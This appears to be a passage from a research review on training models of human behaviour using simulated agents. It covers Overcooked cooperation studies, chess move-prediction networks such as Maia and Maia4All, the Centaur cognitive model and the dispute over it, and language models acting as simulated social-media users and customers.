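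The network trained directly on human choices did better on both sets of gambles. Its 97.8% on the small set is probably inflated, because Zhu and colleagues report cross-validation separately, which suggests that the main figures measure fit to the training data. The results show that a model of rational calculation contains much of the information needed to predict people's choices. They don't show how much human data such a model would save, because the study didn't vary the amount of human data.

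Zhu and colleagues say that the model's internal scales for probability, money and delay quantitatively match those of people. The match is close for probability, where the curvature was 0.58 in the model and about 0.61 in a classic human study. It is less close for money, where losses counted 1.4 times as much as gains in the model and about 2.25 times as much in people.

### Optimal play as a starting point

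Simulating human behaviour is hard, but researchers can often train an agent to do a task well. Yang and colleagues argue that such an agent is a reasonable substitute for a human simulator, since people usually act closer to optimally than to randomly. They call the starting weights obtained this way an optimal behaviour prior.

The researchers tested fine-tuning in Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver as many dishes as they can in 400 time steps. A network first played with copies of itself in a very large number of randomly generated kitchens until it was nearly optimal. The researchers then continued training its weights by behaviour cloning on 20 recorded games, each in a different kitchen, and used another 20 to decide when to stop. They compared it with an otherwise identical network that started from random weights. Each network then played with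 a copy of itself in five new kitchens.

The randomly initialized network earned no reward in any of the five new kitchens. It picked things up and moved about but got stuck before delivering a dish. The pretrained network delivered dishes and earned far more reward, but its prediction loss in these kitchens was 1.70, slightly worse than the other network's 1.60 (lower is better). Freezing all but the pretrained network's last layer reduced its loss to 1.61 and raised its reward in the harder kitchens.

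Yang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to waiting. The recorded players waited in about 55% of time steps because the game runs faster than people act. Training the network with a random start lowered its loss by making it predict "wait" too often, and a cook who mostly waits never finishes a soup. The self-play agent never waited before fine-tuning, but 20 games were enough to teach it to, since waiting is so common in the data.

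If the losses use natural logarithms, as they usually do, a predictor that ignores the kitchen and always gives "wait" a probability of 55% and each of the other five actions 9% would score about 1.41, better than any of the three networks. This suggests that the loss measured little here. An average score can hide whether an observer understands the moments that matter, such as when someone picks up an onion. Scoring the common, uninformative actions separately would show this, and Yang and colleagues did so in their analysis.

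The "human" in this experiment, however, was a simulated planner that chose its next task greedily, planned a route and waited at each step with a probability of 0.5. The researchers fitted only this waiting rate to recordings of real players. When the planner moved, it moved efficiently, so the assumption that people act nearly optimally was largely built into the test. In preliminary runs, two other simulated humans, with random errors fitted to human data, gave similar results. Yang and colleagues list a test with real people as future work.

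They also trained partners to cooperate with each of their models of the human. Partners trained with the pretrained models did best with the simulated human in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by small margins. A partner trained with the random-start model did worse than the self-play agent, which used no human data. Training with a poor model of people can therefore be worse than assuming they play optimally.

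### Search and rescue

Guo, Jena and colleagues, in *Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction*, fine-tuned networks in the same Minecraft rescue setting as Jain and colleagues, but did not transfer them from simulated rescuers to real ones. Each of their two experiments used either only simulated rescuers or only real ones.

One network learned to predict which room a rescuer would enter next, first from recordings of real people in one building and then from up to ten recordings of people in another. It trained faster than a network trained from scratch on the new building but ended up about as accurate, even with few recordings, perhaps because the layout was already available to it from a map of connected rooms. Recordings from the same building with different damage were no more useful than recordings from a different building.

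The second experiment, on the order in which rescuers treat victims, is the one from Jena's thesis that used only rule-based agents. A network trained on missions with two levels of injury needed about 30 missions with three levels to match a network trained from scratch on all the available three-level missions. However, the agents followed similar decision rules in both versions.

In *Coordinating Heterogeneous Teams for Urban Search and Rescue*, Zhao (2022) built planning agents that mimic people and found their behaviour statistically close to that of real rescuers. Zhao then added simulated data to the human data used to train networks that forecast human performance, and the error fell by half. The size of such a reduction depends heavily on how poor the predictions were without the added data. In the gambling study, pretraining cut the error by more than half with 1% of the human data,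 but by almost nothing with all of it.

Augmentation, which adds simulated data to the training set, weights the two sources differently from fine-tuning. Suppose that in some situation 90 of 100 simulated rescuers turn left, but only 12 of 20 real ones do. A network that trains on all 120 examples equally will learn a probability of 102/120, or 85%, although the human rate is 60%. The simulated examples act like the imaginary observations in the earlier prior, and they keep their influence however long training lasts. Fine-tuning uses only human data in its second stage, so the influence of the simulated examples fades as training continues.

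### Adapting to one person

Fine-tuning on data from many people corrects what the simulated agents got wrong about people in general, but a theory-of-mind network must also learn how the particular person it is modeling differs from others. Chess gives the clearest measurements of this second step because online players leave thousands of recorded games. The starting networks in these studies had already learned from human games, so the results don't cover the earlier step from simulated agents to people.

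In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia, a network that predicts the moves of players at a given skill level. They trained a separate copy on each of 400 players and compared it with the version of Maia closest to that player's rating. The table gives the percentage of moves each predicted correctly, leaving out the first ten moves by either side.

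| Games the player had played | Maia | Maia fine-tuned on the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made predictions worse, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues attributed to overfitting. In their tests on players with at least 10,000 games, freezing layers lowered accuracy, and starting from random weights lowered it considerably. The skill level of the players whose games trained the starting network made little difference.

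The individual models were also better at predicting mistakes. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could pick the right player out of 400 about 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. When they used only serious mistakes, accuracy rose to 98.9%. People's errors are therefore far from random, at least in chess, contrary to what a low β in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model implies.

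*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 chess games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of players on the site Lichess have played that many. The paper's system, Maia4All, learns to imitate a player from about 20 games. It starts from Maia-2, a single network with an embedding for each of 11 skill levels, and adapts it in two stages.

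In the first stage, the researchers choose very active players from every skill level, whom they call prototypes. They give each prototype its own embedding and train the whole network on the prototypes' games, which teaches it to respond to differences between individuals as well as between levels. In the second stage, a separate network uses a new player's moves to find the most similar prototypes. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding, and the researchers then train only this embedding on the player's games.

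| Games from the new player | Maia-2, no adaptation | Maia-2, fine-tuned directly | Maia4All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.46 | 51.89 | 53.22 |
| 50 | 51.46 | 51.93 | 53.34 |
| 200 | 51.46 | 51.96 | 53.48 |
| 500 | 51.46 | 51.95 | 53.65 |

Maia4All gained 1.8 points from 20 games, the same gain that McIlroy-Young and colleagues got from 5,000, so Tang and colleagues call their method 250 times more data-efficient. However, the two studies used different players and starting networks, and the earlier method gained 5.2 points from 40,000 games. Maia4All makes a small gain quickly and then improves slowly, adding less than half a point over the last 480 games in the table.

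The choice of prototypes also affects predictions, which got worse when Tang and colleagues drew them from players of a single skill level, whether weak, middling or strong. One would expect this if the first stage supplies the prior.

Like ToMnet, Maia4All keeps the shared weights fixed and uses an embedding to describe the individual. ToMnet produces its embedding in a single pass, and Tang and colleagues tested something similar by averaging the prototypes' embeddings without further training. With 20 games, this predicted 51.67% of moves, only 0.2 points more than unadapted Maia-2. Most of the gain came from training the embedding on the player's own moves. Their matching network had learned to recognise players rather than to predict moves, so a character net might do better. Recognition was much easier, and from 20 games the system picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy.

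Tang and colleagues also compared training all the weights with training only the embedding and freezing the shared weights. Training only the embedding did better with 20 games (53.22% against 52.97%), and training all the weights did better with 500 games (53.95% against 53.65%). Freezing the shared weights amounts to assuming they are already right, which helps when there is little data to contradict that assumption. This may explain why freezing hurt in the earlier chess study, where each player supplied many thousands of games.

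Fine-tuning on one player's games can fail even when the player is famous. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess network that follows written descriptions of playing style, along with 14 versions that are each fine-tuned on one player. Hikaru Nakamura's version gained 3.2 points in predicting his moves in held-out games, and three others gained between 1.7 and 2.9. Seven gained less than a point, and Bobby Fischer's lost half a point. According to the paper, fine-tuning on a single player would take far more of that player's games than exist online. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also had less success with grandmasters. They suspected this was because the strongest players often choose nearly optimal moves, which leaves a model of human habits less to add.

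## Making simulated agents behave more like people

Besides fine-tuning a network after it has learned from simulated agents, researchers can make the agents themselves behave more like people before training. Jain and colleagues tried this with the faux-human agents in their search-and-rescue study. To improve such agents further, researchers need to know what else they lack, and the best evidence comes from games that both people and simulated agents have played.

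### What hand-built agents leave out

The most obvious human behaviors missing from simulated agents are hesitation and inaction. The Overcooked players whom Yang and colleagues recorded waited in about 55% of time steps, and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) also reported that people "rarely move" in this game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a planner that computed the best joint plan for two cooks and assumed that its partner would follow it. Its score dropped sharply with a partner network that imitated people, apparently in large part because people move much more slowly than the plan required. In chess, *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, an engine that models how long people ponder and when they resign. Its developers knew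 of no earlier engine that did so.

Simulated agents usually keep one goal for a whole episode, while people may change theirs. In the rescue game of Zhang and colleagues, players who were saving badly injured victims first had to switch after five minutes, when the untreated ones died. A programmer can write that change into an agent because it happens at a fixed time. Jena's example of a rescuer who changes strategy after seeing victims die is harder to simulate, because the change depends on what that rescuer saw and how they reacted. Such changes are also harder to count than pauses, because a recording shows what people do but not when their goals change.

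McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that chess players' habits are individual enough to identify them. Simulated agents form habits too, but often more rigid ones. In the cooking game studied by Strouse and colleagues, people in kitchens with two pots used their favourite only about 57% of the time, while all but one type of agent relied heavily on a single pot. Neither game has a default option, so these results don't measure how often people accept one.

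People also have limited memory and can't plan very far ahead. A perfect chess player would need little more than the current position, but a person's next move also depends on what has just happened. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that Maia predicted people's moves about three percentage points better when it also saw the last six moves by each player. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because players form plans and reveal weaknesses. The gain can be larger when a network also sees the clock. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.6% accuracy for a network that uses both the clock and past moves, and 47.6% for a version that sees only the position, though the two figures may come from different sets of games.

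People learn during an episode, but most simulated agents don't. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with copies of themselves kept to one route for delivering soup, even when a person stood in the way. The people worked this out and moved aside. The network trained to imitate people could not learn like this because its strategy was fixed.

People also react to being observed or helped. Carroll and colleagues told their participants that they would be playing with an AI, and in many games the person mostly watched the AI or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these participants were testing where it would break. They removed 41 of at most 300 games, including these and others that were incomplete or in which the person did nothing. This made the comparison between agents cleaner, but a theory-of-mind network watching real people would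 have to deal with such behaviour. Help can also change what people do. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues reported that some partners settled into one job, such as filling the pot, which left the participant free to do the other.

### Weakened chess engines and Maia

The simplest way to make an expert agent more human is to weaken it until it plays as badly as a person. Chess is a good test of this idea, because programmers have long weakened engines to give people a fair game, and websites store hundreds of millions of human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared three kinds of program:

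- Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with rules that experts wrote. The researchers weakened it by limiting its search to depths of 1 to 15.
- Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing itself. The researchers used eight versions from different stages of its training.
- Maia has a similar neural network but learned to predict the move a person made, not the best move. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between people in one rating band.

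The test used 10,000 human games from each of nine rating bands on the site Lichess, where the average rating is 1525. It left out each player's first five moves and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. The table gives each program's highest accuracy in any band, and the band where it occurred.

| Program | Highest accuracy (%) | Band it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1 | 1900 |
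| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4 | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1 | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3 | 1100 |
| Leela, later in training | 40.2 | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0 | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8 | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2 | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9 | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, including the versions that played weakly. One of its strongest versions would be the best choice for predicting even a beginner's moves. The version of Leela in the fifth row matched about 40% of moves for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. Only Maia's accuracy peaked near the rating of the players it was trained on. Its worst result was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones, and this equaled the best result for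 either engine.

A weakened engine may lose as often as a person of a given rating, but it makes different mistakes. Limiting search depth is like choosing a low β in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, since both settings control how well an agent does but not which mistakes it makes. An observer trained on such agents would learn to expect the wrong errors. Maia, by contrast, was better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes. Letting Maia look ahead before predicting lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

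Later networks have raised the accuracy further. On a common test set of 884,049 positions from fast games, Monroe and colleagues report 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for Allie and 57.1% for their own network, Maia-3. No one knows how many of the remaining moves are predictable, since players with the same rating often choose different moves. Move accuracy may also be too coarse a measure for some purposes. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Maia-2 on individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%, and concludes that move accuracy is a limited test of playing style.

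### Writing known biases into the agents

Maia learned from millions of human chess games, and few other tasks have that much human data. Where such data is lacking, researchers can build what they already know about people into the agents, as Jain and colleagues did.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, developed a more systematic way to make simulated Overcooked players behave like people. They assume that a person maximises a hidden reward that may differ from the game's score.

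1. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. They draw a random weight for each event. The hidden reward is R(s, a₁, a₂) = φ(s, a₁, a₂) · w, where φ records which events happen when the two players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and w holds the weights.
3. They train two agents together. One maximises the hidden reward and stands in for a biased person, while the other maximises the game's score.
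4. They repeat this with many sets of weights and discard biased agents that produce nearly the same events as others. They then train a final agent to cooperate with those that remain.

An agent with a large weight on tomatoes will cook tomato soup even when onion soup is quicker. Yu and colleagues report that their final agent earned more than competing methods when paired with networks that imitated people, hand-scripted partners and real people. Participants also rated it the most helpful.

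The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that makes it a rational choice. A hidden reward of zero for every event satisfies the theorem, because a player who is indifferent to all outcomes has no reason to play differently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that randomly weighting a list of events will produce the strategies that people use. For example, a cook who hates being crowded can appear in the population only if the list includes an event such as standing next to the other player. The theorem also doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner, as the participants in Carroll and colleagues' study did.

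### Making the population diverse

Researchers can avoid listing biases by making the population of simulated agents so varied that people's behavior is likely to fall within its range. Strouse and colleagues did this in Overcooked without any human data, using Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents from different random starting points, each playing with copies of itself, and kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A final agent then learned to cooperate with all 96. The random starting points produced different conventions, such as which way to go round a counter, and the three versions supplied different levels of skill.

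A test of which kind of variety mattered paired each final agent with a network that imitated people. Each score is the number of soups delivered in a 540-step game.

| Partners in training | Soups delivered |
|---|---|
| 32 agents at three levels of skill | 10.6 |
| The same, with varied network designs | 9.9 |
| 32 fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 |

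Variety in skill made the largest difference. Varied network designs helped only when the population had no variety in skill. The number of agents mattered less than how they differed. Four agents, each at three levels of skill (12 partners in all), gave a score of 8.4, compared with 4.7 from 32 fully trained agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

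Yu and colleagues show that a varied population of simulated agents can still lack some of the ways people play. In one of their kitchens, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every agent in the population they built with Fictitious Co-Play cooked only onion soup, because it earned more. When the agent trained with this population met a partner who preferred tomatoes, it put onions in the same pot, and the resulting soups were worth nothing. Training more agents in the same way would hardly have helped, since they would have had the same reason to avoid tomatoes.

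*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that aims to fill in the gaps between simulated agents' playing styles. GAMMA trains one network to compress a player's recorded game into a short vector, much as ToMnet's character net does, and another to play in the style the vector describes. New vectors produce players whose styles combine those in the recordings, so the method can create many partners without training each one separately. But if all the recorded players cook onions, the new players are still unlikely to cook tomatoes.

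### Fitting the simulator to human records

A third approach is to make the simulated agents imitate recordings of people. Carroll and colleagues used behaviour cloning on about 16 Overcooked games per kitchen. They split these in half and trained a network on each half, one to serve as a training partner and the other to stand in for people in tests. With so little data, they had to describe the state of the game to the networks with 64 hand-chosen features. The networks still sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other repeatedly, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. The researchers had also removed games in which two players earned less than roughly what one could earn alone, so their simulated people left out the worst players.

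In *Synthetically Generating Human-like Data for Sequential Decision Making Tasks* (2023), Brandt and Dasgupta started from a very small set of human records in three maze games. They rewarded an agent for copying what a person did in the same square and, when it strayed, for moving back towards squares people had visited. They then used the agent to generate more data. The synthetic players always finished the games, and their paths were close to the human ones on a measure of path similarity. But in squares no person had visited, the agent's behaviour came from the researchers' reward, which also favoured squares nearer the goal. The method therefore assumes that people in those squares would head for the goal, as most hand-built agents do.

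Liang and colleagues use less human data. They turn a few human games into vectors, estimate where these lie among all the vectors and draw more training partners from that region. The network has already learned how to play from simulated agents, so the human games mainly determine which styles it should produce most often. A few games are unlikely to include every style, however, so rare ones may still be missing. Language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing, are another possible source of simulated people.

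### Testing the agents with human partners

Overcooked is the main test of whether diverse or fitted populations prepare an agent for real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one agent for five games of 400 steps, each in a different kitchen. The agent trained with imitators of people scored higher than agents trained only with other agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead over the agent trained with copies of itself was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but not when the researchers included games they had removed (p = 0.06).

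Strouse and colleagues then tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup, which averaged $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, trained with a diverse population, delivered significantly more soups than the one trained with imitators of people (p < 0.001). Participants also preferred it, though by a small margin (p = 0.047). They preferred the agent trained with imitators to one trained within a group of other agents, although those two did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

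This suggested that researchers could do without human data, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because Strouse and colleagues trained their imitators on about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had. Liang and colleagues later compared simulated and human training data in a study with human partners. Contrary to earlier published results, they found that human data worked very well, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. GAMMA improved the agents with either kind of data.

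*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one kitchen. Only the agent trained with CoMeDi, the paper's own method, scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). People followed several different conventions in these games.

More recent studies make the test harder in different ways. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) asked 40 people to play six rounds, each with a different agent, in two of the most complex kitchens, one of which lets a pair make two different dishes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to see how well agents adapt to a person within a game. Each participant played with a new adaptive agent, with GAMMA and with an agent trained against a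 whole population. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) did not tell people which method controlled their partner. It recorded collisions and asked people to rate the teamwork after every game.

### Why a good partner may infer very little

An agent can be a good partner without knowing what a person wants. In Overcooked, an agent that adds onions to any pot that needs them, serves any soup that is ready and steps aside when someone blocks its way would do well with most people in most kitchens without inferring their goals. The goal is also rarely in doubt. The instructions in *CooT* (2025), for example, tell every player to serve as many orders as possible. Strouse and colleagues say their agents are designed to collaborate on one task, not to infer human preferences in general.

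*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that Overcooked needs little inference. The researchers trained an agent on situations it might encounter with an unfamiliar partner, and it then had much less difficulty with new partners. They concluded that most earlier failures came from agents meeting unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their results. Their imitators behaved more randomly than other agents, so training with them may have exposed the final agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because their planner could handle any situation and still did badly when paired with a network that imitated people, but they did not rule it out.

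In the same study, the imitators predicted real people much less accurately than they predicted the stand-ins, but training with them still produced a better partner. The agents trained without human data were also poor predictors of what people would do. They often gave almost no probability to the action a person took, so Carroll and colleagues had to set a minimum of 0.001 to keep the error calculable. The example with the α = 0.01 observer has the same problem of near-zero probabilities.

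A team's score also depends on how well the person understands the agent. People who learn to step out of an agent's way raise the team's score, even though the agent has inferred nothing. In some kitchens, each player can make and serve soup alone, so a pair can score without cooperating. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) therefore evaluates teams by how much the players depend on each other.

The kitchen with distant tomatoes is a better test, because an agent that misreads its partner there spoils the soup. But an agent could still do well by adding whatever ingredient is already in the pot. A direct test would have the agent play one game with a person, then predict which ingredient that person will fetch first in a new kitchen.

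## Language models as simulated people

Yu and colleagues built biased cooks for Overcooked, but the cooks could only have preferences about events that the researchers had listed. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people dither, lose their temper, change their minds and go back to the same shop out of habit. Researchers now use these models to simulate people, partly because they don't have to program each habit separately.

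### Producing the population

The simplest method is a persona prompt, a text describing whom the model should imitate and what that person wants. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses such prompts to give each simulated customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight, and some constraints before it chats with the agent.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program samples one according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many conversations. Sampling mostly varies what one character happens to say, but people differ from one another in consistent ways. Sampling produces such differences only if the model stays consistent with its earlier choices. Otherwise the researcher has to vary the persona.

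The third method is fine-tuning on records of what people did, which researchers can combine with personas. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes adding participants' ages, nationalities and questionnaire scores to the training data, so that a model could simulate, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task.

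A researcher who trains a theory-of-mind network on prompted language models writes each agent's goal and therefore knows it, provided the model sticks to its role. A model fine-tuned on human records may behave more like people, but the researcher again faces the problem of labelling real people's goals. Neither method supplies labels for beliefs.

### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known model fine-tuned on human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they rewrote as text. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants and covers gambles, memory, learning from examples, and games in which people must discover which option pays best.

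The researchers built Centaur by freezing Llama's weights and training small added components amounting to 0.15% of its parameters. Only the words that recorded a participant's response counted towards the training error. The prompt contains the participant's session so far, so Centaur predicts each choice from the person's earlier ones, much as ToMnet uses past episodes. When researchers feed Centaur its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it simulates a participant.

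Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments not included in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log probability of the choices people made, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
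| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with unknown payoffs | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

If the logarithms are natural, the first row means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models, which psychologists designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The score on logical reasoning is hard to judge. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which gives five options per question, and an even guess among five would score 1.61.

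Some of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models may come from the way Binz and colleagues fitted them. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for all participants, so it could not adjust to someone unusually cautious, for example, whereas Centaur could infer this from the person's earlier choices. For the new experiments, the researchers took the cognitive models' parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. This worked poorly on the three-option task, where a cognitive model fitted to a two-option task scored 0.98, not much better than an even guess (1.10).

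Centaur's simulated participants also varied realistically. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to a particular place, where a second choice may be rewarded. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded, while others take into account where each first choice usually leads. Centaur's simulations included both kinds and mixtures of them, as the human data did. This matters for training an observer, which would learn little about individual differences if every simulated participant were average.

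Another simulation reverses the use of a ToMnet on people by having Centaur, which was trained on people, predict an artificial agent. Participants in the original study predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in economic games. In the same task, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and the agent's with 35%. Binz and colleagues took this as a sign that Centaur is human-like, since people had shown the same pattern. It also suggests that a model trained on people can predict artificial agents poorly.

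### The dispute over what Centaur learned

A person's choices are often predictable from the choices just before them. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to these sequential patterns. When they removed the description of the task, Centaur still did better than the cognitive models. When they removed the history of choices in other tasks, it did worse.

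Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They compared the original text with three altered versions:

- Without the instructions, but with the account of each round, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With a misleading instruction always to answer "J", it also beat them on all four.
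- With nothing but the sequence of choices, it beat them on two.

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding still conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The misleading instruction is the weakest part of their case. The text after it showed the person pressing other keys too, and Centaur was trained to predict what that person did next. A competent observer would infer that the person was ignoring the instruction. The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss, because the cognitive models had information about the task and still predicted worse than Centaur on two of the four tasks.

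An observer can reasonably use a person's past choices to predict their next one, since people tend to repeat themselves. But a network that has learned only this tendency will make mistakes when the situation changes. For example, if someone always accepts the default and the default changes, the network will predict the old option. Centaur's results on new experiments suggest that it learned more than repetition, but settling the question would require a test in which repeating a past choice and pursuing the person's goal lead to different choices.

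Two other studies raise doubts about how special Centaur's results are. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-step task but no training on it. These models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, applied Centaur's training method to a smaller model and a large set of gambles. The model's mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 1.55. In earlier work, a network designed for gambles had reached 1.13 and a version of prospect theory with neural components 2.04. A purpose-built network may therefore still predict people better when there is plenty of data on one task, though the smaller language model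 put Centaur's method at a disadvantage in this comparison.

Critics also object to what the developers inferred from Centaur's accuracy. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues similarly argue that two systems can produce the same choices by different mechanisms. The difference in mechanism matters a good deal if researchers want to infer a simulated person's beliefs from Centaur's internal state, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with their agents, but less if Centaur only has to supply behaviour for an observer to watch.

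Centaur's developers had not responded to Liu and Ding's criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In it, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study, said that testing four tasks doesn't refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof. The paper by Jagadish and colleagues, all six of whom worked on Centaur, comes closest to an answer. They say it is still debated whether such models can generalise to entirely new experiments, but that current evidence supports this to some extent. The risks they list are shortcuts, a bias towards Western and educated populations, and a drift towards "average" subjects. They recommend testing the models on tasks designed to expose shortcuts and recalibrating them regularly on human data.

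### Simulated users of a social network

People can write anything on a social network, whereas psychology experiments offer participants a few options. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) measured how closely a language model reproduces what users of X wrote. They collected posts by American and German legislators from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies, and kept only the most active accounts.

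They compared two versions of a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One received only a prompt, which contained either the politician's name, party and topic or examples of the user's earlier replies. The other was also fine-tuned on users' real messages. The table gives two measures of similarity between the generated messages and the ones people actually wrote. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, measures shared words and phrases. The other measure is the correlation between the sentiment of the generated and real messages.

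| Task | BLEU, prompt only | BLEU, fine-tuned | Sentiment, prompt only | Sentiment, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Prompting alone reproduced little of what people wrote in either language. Fine-tuning helped most with English replies. The researchers had collected 17.8 million examples of these before filtering, compared with 185,000 in German. They suggest that English also benefits because Llama's original training included more English text. The sentiment figures for German are less reliable because the measuring tool was built for English.

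Münker and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right for 97.8% of the English examples and 70.5% of the German ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a post as ignored if the user had not replied to it, although the user may never have seen it. The English network may therefore have partly learned whose posts each user sees. This resembles the mistake about defaults, since it treats inaction as a decision.

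They conclude that researchers should run simulations only in the setting where they fitted and checked the simulated users. A model that simulates English-speaking users realistically may simulate Germans poorly.

### Simulated customers

Developers of AI assistants need many test conversations, so they often have one language model play the customer while another plays the assistant. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three different people for each task. Then they had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

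*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, used 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. Its participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. The figures below are percentages of the customer's turns. The simulated customer in the first four rows is GPT-4o.

| Customer's turns that | Study | Simulated | People |
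|---|---|---|---|
| are short | Zhou and colleagues | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| contain polite wording | Zhou and colleagues | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| express uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| switch to a different approach | Zhou and colleagues | 19.1 | 8.4 |
| contain polite wording | Seshadri and colleagues | 39.2 | 19.9 |
| ask a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, whereas people would ask for help with a return and wait for the assistant to request the order number. When the assistant made a mistake, people sometimes complained, while simulated customers politely tried something else. Not every model erred in the same direction. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of turns. It also sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

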